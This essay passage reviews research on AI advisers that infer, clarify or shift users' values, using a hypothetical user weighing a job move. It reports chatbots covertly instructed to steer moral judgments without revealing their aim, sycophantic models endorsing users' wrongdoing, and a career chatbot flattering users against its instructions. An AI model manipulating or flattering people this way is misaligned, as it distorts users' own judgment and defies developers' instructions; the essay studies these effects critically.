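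The researchers picked out the problem conversations, so their numbers don't show how often the chatbot failed, and the chatbot used a model that is now well out of date. But any adviser that has to guess about a person could stereotype them in the same way. If Ana had told the chatbot little about herself, it might have filled in the rest with what it associated with women her age.

### A month of chat and a questionnaire

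An AI adviser might not need to ask Ana about her values if it could infer them from what she says about her days. Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, tested this with 20 people in their twenties, whom they recruited through their own networks. Over about a month, each person chatted casually with Day, a chatbot running on Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers had instructed Day to behave like a curious friend, without mentioning values in the instructions. People sent it an average of 159 messages about things like work, gaming, family worries and what they had eaten.

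The participants also filled in a questionnaire based on Schwartz's theory of values. It has 57 items, three for each of 19 values, and asks people how much they resemble someone who, for example, thinks it is important to be wealthy. They answered on a scale from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). A language model then answered the same items on each person's behalf, using only the chats, and the researchers discussed the results with the participants in a two-hour interview.

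The model matched the person's answer exactly 30.1% of the time and came within one point 63.6% of the time. The correlation between the two sets of scores was about 0.58, which Yun and colleagues call moderate. Coming within one point is easier than it sounds, because answering 4 to every item would achieve it whenever the person had answered 3, 4 or 5.

The results for particular values make this clearer. The last column shows weighted kappa, which is 0 when two sets of answers agree no better than chance and 1 when they agree perfectly.

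| Value | Same answer | Within one point | Agreement beyond chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 46.0% | 79.4% | 0.41 |
| Humility | 28.6% | 58.7% | 0.48 |
| Independent thought | 38.1% | 74.6% | 0.01 |
| Tradition | 19.0% | 54.0% | 0.15 |
| Wealth | 22.2% | 49.2% | 0.11 |

The model's predictions about independent thought were usually close, but they barely distinguished one person from another. Assuming that everyone in their twenties likes to think for themselves could have worked about as well. The questionnaire may be partly responsible, because people's answers to its three items on that value weren't very consistent with each other. The model's predictions about achievement and humility did capture some differences between individuals.

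The model also tended to overestimate how much people cared about self-direction, meaning the freedom to think and act for themselves, and to underestimate how much they cared about tradition. Yun and colleagues suspect that this bias came from its training data. An adviser with the same bias might conclude from what Ana says about the job that she wants independence, and treat her wish to be near her parents as minor. Twenty young people are too few to show how common this bias is, but it would push many users in the same direction, whereas individual counsellors' quirks vary.

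Some mistakes came from what people had not said. One man had never talked about national security, so the model rated him a 2 for how much he cared about a secure and stable society, although he had rated himself a 5. Another man had mentioned a cheap but good kebab, and the model took this as evidence that he didn't care about being wealthy, which he thought was "super forced". Ana may hardly mention her father to a chatbot for months because nothing is wrong, but he may matter to her more than most of what she does mention.

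The questionnaire isn't a perfect standard either. One participant realised she had misread some of the items, and another thought she had chosen answers near the middle out of cultural habit. A third had rated herself 5 for caring about nature, but when she saw that the model's rating was 2, she accepted that she did little for it. When a person's ratings conflict with her conversations, either may be wrong. Other evidence, such as what she does over the following year, would help to decide between them.

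In another part of the interview, participants rated how closely answers that a model had written in their name resembled their own, without knowing how the model had produced each one. Answers based on their chats scored 77%, answers based only on their 19 questionnaire scores scored 73%, and answers based on random values scored 51%. A month of conversation did only slightly better than a questionnaire that takes about 20 minutes, and some of that advantage may have come from the model copying how people write. The chats helped most with details, such as one person's interest in national parks and fear of heights.

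### Why being convinced is not accuracy

By the end of the study, 13 of the 20 participants were convinced that AI can understand human values. But when they had compared two charts of their values without knowing which was which, 15 had chosen the one from their own questionnaire over the one the model had inferred. At least eight of the 13 had therefore preferred the questionnaire's chart to the model's. They could consistently believe that AI can understand values in general and that it had made mistakes about theirs, so the number of people convinced doesn't measure how often the model was right.

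The model's explanations, rather than its accuracy, may have impressed participants. It gave a reason for each rating, written in the first person and often in something like the participant's own style. After the man with the low score for national security read its explanation, he said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." He may have learned something about himself, or he may have given up a value he held because the model explained fluently why he didn't hold it. Yun and colleagues recognise this danger and treat participants' comments as evidence of how the system seemed to them, not of whether it was correct.

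The explanations may not have described how the model reached its ratings. Johnson and colleagues discuss the view that when people explain their own thinking, they invent a plausible story about it rather than observe it. They say that current AI systems seem to do the same. If so, a clear and personal explanation gives Ana one plausible story connecting her messages to a value, but a skilled writer could probably connect the same messages to a different value.

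On questions they had written themselves, participants gave an average of 4.83 out of 6 to answers based on their chats and 2.27 to answers from a persona designed to disagree with them. They could therefore at least tell a rough likeness from its opposite, and would not have accepted just any answer. A harder test would compare the chat-based answers with answers based on someone similar, such as another student of the same age with the same worries. It would also help to give the same messages to a close friend and see whether the friend or the AI better predicted the participant's questionnaire answers.

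Ana could ask an AI adviser to write down its predictions before she answers. If it predicts that she would turn down the job at twice the salary, but she finds she would take it, the adviser got something wrong, however well it explains the prediction afterwards.

### Predicting what a patient would choose

When a patient loses the ability to make medical decisions, a relative usually has to decide for her, which often means predicting what she would want. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* describes the usual standard, substituted judgement, in which the relative makes the choice the patient would have made, out of respect for the person who used to decide for herself. According to *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, a review of the arguments on both sides, most people never write down their wishes in advance, and the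 documents that do exist often don't cover the situation that arises.

Relatives aren't very good at predicting patients' treatment preferences. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* cites a systematic review that found they were wrong in about a third of cases. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* claims they are no more reliable than chance. If the choice is whether to have a treatment, random guessing would be wrong half the time, so the review's figure is somewhat better than chance.

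A coin flip may also be too low a bar for judging predictions of what a patient would choose. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* reports a survey in which most seriously ill patients said they would not choose a treatment if they would survive with severe physical or mental impairment. Somebody who predicted "no" for all of them would be right about most of them without having met any. Predictions by a relative or a computer have to be more accurate than this to show knowledge of the individual patient.

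Computer predictions of this kind started with statistics about groups. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* traces the idea to 2007 and credits the first formal proposal to Annette Rid and David Wendler in 2014. They suggested asking large numbers of people about their backgrounds, health, values and experiences, and which treatments they would want in imagined situations. A statistical model could then estimate what an unconscious patient would probably want, based on the answers of people like her. For Ana, the estimate would reflect what people of her age, education and religion tend to choose.

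More recent proposals would personalise the prediction, for example by training a language model on what the patient herself has written. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* defends the general aim, noting that relatives often guess wrongly and find the responsibility very stressful, and that there is often no medically best treatment. When the right choice depends on how the patient would weigh the risks, even a moderately accurate prediction could help the family.

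But nobody has yet shown that these systems would be more accurate than relatives. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests they may be, but acknowledges that research has not yet compared the two. It also cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences unpredictably. Such changes limit the accuracy of both relatives and computers, which have to rely on what the patient said in the past.

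Medical records might also be a poor source to learn from. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* describes a study in which the orders in patients' records matched the patients' stated preferences in only 30.2% of cases. A model that predicted the orders perfectly would often be wrong about what the patient had asked for.

Ana can still speak for herself, so she needs a prediction less. If she already leans towards one city, a system that had read her messages might detect this before she notices it. But if she hasn't ranked the cities yet, there is no preference for it to find. It might still correctly predict that she will stay, because people in her position usually let the deadline pass, but that would be a poor reason for her to stay.

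## Do conversations with AI change the values they are meant to clarify?

Ana may start talking to an AI system with no ranking of the two cities and finish with one. The system may have helped her work it out from what she already cared about. But the conversation may also have changed how much she cares about her work compared with her partner, even if the system never recommended either city.

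Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, tested whether this can happen. One of the dilemmas they used, about a better-paid job in another city, is almost the same as Ana's.

### A chatbot with instructions not to advise

The experiment had 200 American participants and three rounds. In each round, a participant read a real dilemma posted online, wrote at least 30 words of advice to the person who posted it, and answered part of a values questionnaire. Besides the job offer, the dilemmas were about an 18-year-old whose stepfather wanted him to study law instead of becoming a personal trainer, and a 23-year-old who wanted to move out but did most of the caring for a younger sibling. In each dilemma, someone's own ambitions or freedom conflicted with other people's needs or wishes.

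AI appeared only in the middle round. Before writing their advice, 150 participants discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, 50 with each. All three models were given the same instructions to act as a "thinking partner" and help the person reason, without recommending an action, arguing for any value or settling the dilemma. The instructions named no values. Every conversation opened with the same question about the main things worth weighing. Participants then typed freely until they had sent five messages or ten minutes had passed. The other 50 participants read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations in the dilemma, and could not reply to it.

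Rahman and colleagues used the same questionnaire as *AI and My Values*. In it, people rate how much they resemble the people in 57 short descriptions. The researchers split the descriptions into three sets of 19 so that nobody rated the same one twice. They had first checked with 100 other people that each set gave much the same results as the full questionnaire.

They then sorted most of the descriptions into four groups. Openness to change covers freedom, novelty and enjoyment, and self-enhancement covers success and power. Together these make up what the researchers call *personal focus*. Conservation, which covers security, tradition and conformity, and self-transcendence, which covers care for other people and for nature, make up *social focus*. The main score was

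F = (4O + 3E)/7 − (5C + 5T)/10,

where O, E, C and T are a person's average ratings for openness, self-enhancement, conservation and self-transcendence. The other numbers are how many descriptions each set contains from each group. F is therefore the average of seven personal ratings minus the average of ten social ones. Someone who rates everything a point higher than her neighbour does gets the same score, so F measures what she puts first and not how enthusiastically she fills in forms.

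Suppose Ana's personal ratings average 4.0 and her social ratings average 4.4. Her score is −0.4, which is slightly on the social side and typical of the groups' starting scores in the experiment. If she later rates three of the seven personal descriptions one point higher and changes nothing else, her score rises to about 0.03.

Writing advice and answering questions about values could change someone's score without any help from AI. To allow for this, the researchers subtracted the reading group's change from each chat group's change:

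effect = (chat after − chat before) − (reading after − reading before).

### A shift that faded by the next task

All three chat groups moved towards personal focus. The shift was larger than in the reading group by 0.43 points with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini. These differences are 0.37 to 0.51 of a standard deviation, a small to medium effect. The largest is about what would result if everyone in the group raised three ratings by a point, as Ana did in the example.

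Most of the change came from higher ratings for self-enhancement, while average ratings for self-transcendence fell by at most 0.2 points. People who had talked to a chatbot therefore said that success and power mattered more to them, but that other people mattered only slightly less, if at all. For Ana, this would be like leaving a conversation keener on the job but about as fond of her partner as before.

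In the last round, when participants had a new dilemma and no AI, the chat groups no longer differed reliably from the reading group. The gap narrowed partly because the effect of the chats wore off, with the chat groups' scores falling by 0.20 to 0.27 points, but about a third of the change came from the reading group, whose scores rose by 0.11. All the groups ended somewhat more focused on personal values than they had begun. The tasks themselves, or answering questions about values several times in half an hour, may have caused this shared shift, with the chats adding a larger, temporary one.

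One difference did appear in the last round, when people who had used ChatGPT or Gemini had become more alike in how sharply they ranked some values above others, though not in which values they put first. Rahman and colleagues had no clear explanation for this.

Participants' opinions of the chatbot barely predicted how far their values shifted. They rated its likeability, intelligence, trustworthiness and four other qualities, and all three models scored well. Together, the ratings accounted for 7.5% of the variation in the shifts, which could easily be chance. If Ana found an AI adviser pleasant and fair, she would have learned almost nothing about whether it had influenced her.

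### What the experiment leaves open

Participants advised strangers, and someone who tells a stranger to take a job doesn't have to leave a partner behind. Ana's values might therefore change less when the decision is her own. But they might change more, since she would probably talk for longer and say more about herself.

The researchers also did not score what people recommended, so participants may have become more focused on personal values without changing their recommendations. People's advice did share more words and ideas with their own conversations than with other people's conversations with the same model about the same dilemma. But different people's advice did not become more alike, and nobody could have spotted the common shift in values by reading one person's advice.

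The cause of the shift is also unclear. The chat groups spent a median of nearly four minutes longer on that round than the readers did. The fixed text only repeated considerations already in the dilemma, whereas a live conversation could bring in new ones. Rahman and colleagues suggest that the models passed on their own bias, because earlier tests found that commercial AI systems tend to express the values of Western, wealthy, educated populations. But the study did not vary the values the models expressed, so this is a guess. It also had no group that talked to a person or spent the extra minutes writing alone. Ten minutes with a sympathetic friend who asks what you want might have the same effect.

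Even so, a temporary shift can matter if it comes just before a decision. Even if people's general values are fairly steady over the years, Ana could talk to an AI system at eleven at night and accept the job half an hour later, before her priorities return to normal by morning.

### A chatbot with instructions to persuade

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) deliberately set up a chatbot to steer people's moral judgments. They asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate how immoral eight acts were on a scale from 1 to 9. In one, a manager promotes a relative who does her job badly. In another, a teacher hits a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep. Participants rated each act, talked to a chatbot for five minutes, and then rated the act again.

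For four of the acts, the chatbot tried to change the rating. It argued for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for strictness if the rating was below 5. When the chatbot pushed for strictness, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. When it pushed for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 two weeks later. Average ratings of the other four acts barely changed.

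The evidence is stronger for the immediate effect than for the lasting one. The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people answer again. Teng and colleagues therefore looked separately at the high and low ratings of acts the chatbot had not argued about. These ratings did not change during the session, so drift doesn't explain the shift straight after the persuasive chats. Two weeks later, however, the high ratings had fallen without any persuasion, so part of the leniency people still showed may have been drift.

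The comparison with neutral chats is also limited, because those chats were about unrelated topics, such as whether the participant preferred dogs or cats. Five minutes of such conversation didn't change participants' opinions of nepotism, but a balanced discussion of nepotism still might. Rahman and colleagues tested something closer to that kind of discussion.

Despite the title, the participants may not have changed their values. Someone can judge the manager less harshly after thinking about the pressure his family put on him, while still caring about fairness as much as before. The ratings of how much punishment people deserved, which the chatbot had not tried to change, shifted much less consistently.

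The chatbot's instructions are the most worrying part of the study for anyone who uses an AI adviser. The researchers described it as an empathetic coach with a "neutral position" and told it to raise considerations through questions and comparisons, to acknowledge the person's reasons before adding a new perspective, and never to reveal which way it was pushing. A good counsellor does most of this. Participants found the chatbot about as likeable and convincing as the one that talked about pets. The researchers conclude that participants did not notice the attempt to persuade them, but they may have noticed it and not minded.

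### Advice that agrees too readily

An AI adviser can also influence Ana by flattering her or agreeing with whatever she says, which researchers call *sycophancy*. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared the replies of 11 AI models with those of human advisers and found that the models endorsed what users had done 49% more often. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Readers had decided that all of these people were in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time. Companies have since replaced some of these models, including GPT-4o, so current systems may do better or worse.

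In one of the paper's three experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI system that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. On a seven-point scale, those who received endorsement rated themselves about one point higher on being in the right and about half a point lower on willingness to apologise or make amends. In their letters to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement.

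These figures compare flattering replies with disapproving ones. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, partly because people often took "neutral" replies as agreement. Some of the difference may therefore come from disapproval making people humbler. This makes the effect of flattery alone harder to measure, though it would not make the flattery harmless.

Flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. If Ana complains to such a system that her partner is being selfish about the move, she may get sympathy but no questions about what her partner would be giving up. She would still value the relationship, but she would be thinking about it with much of the relevant information missing. She would probably also go back, since people trusted the flattering system more and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

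Over a longer period, flattery may also affect how people feel about talking to each other. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) assigned 1,400 American adults to a flattering, challenging or neutral AI system, or to none. Those with an AI system discussed personal problems with it 12 times over three weeks. If the paper's conclusion is right, a flattering adviser could change Ana's choice without discussing the job, by making her evenings at home feel more effortful.

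### Following advice and handing over the decision

People do act on what AI systems tell them. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, in which 2,302 people talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the model's advice.

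That figure needs careful interpretation, because trying a new recipe and leaving a job both count as following advice, and 59.5% of the people who had only talked about hobbies also said they had followed advice. But even when the problem was very serious, 62% said they had done what the model advised. People followed advice about careers less often than advice about health.

Following the advice did not noticeably improve people's lives. Those who had received personal advice felt slightly worse for a time, and in the long run they were no better off than those who had talked about their hobbies. One conversation may be too little to change anyone's well-being, but some improvement would have been encouraging evidence that the model was helping people see what mattered to them and live by it.

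Giving the model personal details about users raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. The advice may have suited people better, or they may have trusted it more because it mentioned things they recognised. An adviser that knows more about Ana can help her more, but it can also more easily phrase a suggestion so that she thinks it was her own idea.

People who follow advice may still be judging for themselves what matters. Ana might follow advice because it confirmed what she already thought, or because she examined the reasons and found them good. Some evidence suggests that people do examine the reasons. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which few people adopted an AI system's moral advice when it came with a poor justification.

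In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) looked more directly at how much people want an AI adviser to decide. They measured the values of 121 people with a questionnaire and showed them eight everyday dilemmas, each with replies from three AI advisers. The first adviser recommended the option that the person's values seemed to favour, for reasons based on those values. The second recommended the same option for different reasons. The third used the person's values to argue for the opposite option. People said they would consult the third adviser most often, in 40% of cases.

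In one example, a parent who puts family first has to choose between a promotion and more time with her children. The adviser who appeals to her values but argues for the opposite option tells her to take the promotion, because the money will help her care for them in the long run. An adviser could make the same argument to Ana about her partner. It might show her a way of caring for her partner that she had overlooked, but it might also sell her the job in words she finds hard to resist. Park and colleagues used a questionnaire to infer which option people favoured, so some participants may have preferred the adviser who recommended what they already wanted to do.

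People were much more careful when they imagined giving the AI system control. For new problems, they rejected all three advisers 12% of the time when they only had to consult one, but 38% of the time when the adviser would act for them. This is reassuring about open delegation, but less so about what may happen to someone who thinks she is only consulting, because there is no particular moment when she could refuse to hand over control.

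### Telling clarifying from steering

Any useful conversation about Ana's values will change some of her thoughts. An adviser clarifies her values if the change depends mainly on what she cares about and the facts of her situation, and steers her if it depends mainly on the adviser.

The clearest sign of steering is that the result follows the adviser's direction, as it did in Teng and colleagues' experiment. Ana could try something similar by discussing the job in two separate conversations, asking the AI in the first what she might regret about going and in the second what she might regret about staying. If the first leaves her wanting to stay and the second leaves her wanting to go, those preferences reflect the conversations more than her own values.

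When different people shift in the same direction, that is also reason to suspect that the conversation changed their values rather than clarified them. If it helped each person see her own priorities, someone who had been neglecting her career should move one way and someone who had been neglecting her family the other. The three chat groups in *Deflecting the Value Compass* moved the same way on average, though that average could hide people who moved in the opposite direction. A common shift could also come from clarification, because people may at first give a stranger the advice that sounds least selfish, then admit after some discussion that ambition matters to them too. To test this, researchers could ask participants a few weeks later which of their answers seemed more honest.

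How long a change lasts doesn't reliably show whether it came from a real discovery or an outside influence. The effects of deliberate persuasion seem to have lasted for two weeks, although perhaps in weakened form, while those of a conversation meant to be neutral disappeared within the hour. A true insight can also fade. Ana might see clearly on Sunday that she has been neglecting her father, and forget it by Wednesday because work is busy.

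She can't rely on how the conversation felt, either. People liked the persuasive chatbot as much as the harmless one, rated flattering advice higher than criticism, and gave models good ratings whether or not their own values had changed.

It would be more useful to ask whether a person would accept the influence if she could see all of it. Suppose Ana learns that an AI system mentioned career growth nine times and her partner twice. If she accepts this because she hadn't thought about career growth at all and needed to, the system probably helped her. If she feels tricked, it probably didn't. The test is weaker when she doesn't know what the system left out, and she might defend a conclusion simply because she now holds it. But it relies on her own standards, as a clarifying conversation is supposed to do.

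### Which safeguards work

People's priorities shifted even though Rahman and colleagues told the AI system not to recommend anything, the simplest safeguard. An adviser who never says "take the job" still chooses which considerations to mention, in what order, and how long to spend on each.

Telling users that they are talking to a machine doesn't seem to help much. In another experiment by Cheng and colleagues, half the participants believed that a person had written the reply and half that an AI system had. Those who believed it came from an AI system trusted its source less, but the flattery affected their judgement just as much. Changing the tone from warm to machine-like made no reliable difference to participants' judgement either. Teng and colleagues cite a study of biased writing assistants in which warning people about the bias did not stop their attitudes from shifting.

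Developers can also instruct a model to behave better, but it may not follow the instructions. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2026) examined conversations from a trial in which some young adults spent four days reflecting on their careers with a chatbot built on GPT-4o. Its instructions were to challenge people gently and not to flatter them, but it praised them in half of its messages and almost never challenged them. It did follow instructions that were easy to check, such as a limit on the length of its replies.

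In the larger of the trial's two studies, people who had used the chatbot were afterwards slightly less committed to their career plans and slightly more doubtful about them than people who had used the form. They were also more flexible, and a month later they were exploring a wider range of careers. Whether that is a bad result depends on the plans, since someone who had settled on law to please her parents might be better off doubting that choice.

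Nepal and colleagues found no link between the chatbot's praise and how people fared. This doesn't contradict the research on flattery, because calling an answer thoughtful is very different from telling someone that they were right and their partner was wrong. But they found that the people whom the chatbot pressed most often for a decision ended up with the most doubts. The form asked for each decision once, while the chatbot asked again if someone hesitated. The pressure may have caused the doubts, but people who already had doubts would also have hesitated more and so been asked more often. Nepal and colleagues recommend limiting how often a chatbot may ask for a decision and having it accept a refusal. A developer could count the requests, but nobody has yet tested whether these changes would help.

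Filters work better when people can agree on what to filter out. In the trial at the UK AI Security Institute, a second model screened every message for harmful advice and replaced those it flagged. After the trial, the researchers judged that 0.09% of the messages might have been harmful, and the filter had blocked all of them. To build the filter, they had asked doctors, therapists and career coaches to grade examples of harmful advice. A filter for undue emphasis on Ana's career would be much harder to build, because the graders would first have to agree on how much emphasis her career deserves.

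An easier safeguard, based on the form in the career trial, is for Ana to write down her priorities and which way she is leaning before she opens the chat, as she might before asking a human adviser for his opinion. Rahman and colleagues suggest that anyone who uses an AI system to find out people's values should also measure them before the conversation, by a separate method, or again after a delay. A profile of Ana's values made at the end of a chat may partly reflect the chat's influence on her. If the system then stores that profile and bases next month's advice on it, a shift in her values that would have faded overnight could go on influencing her.
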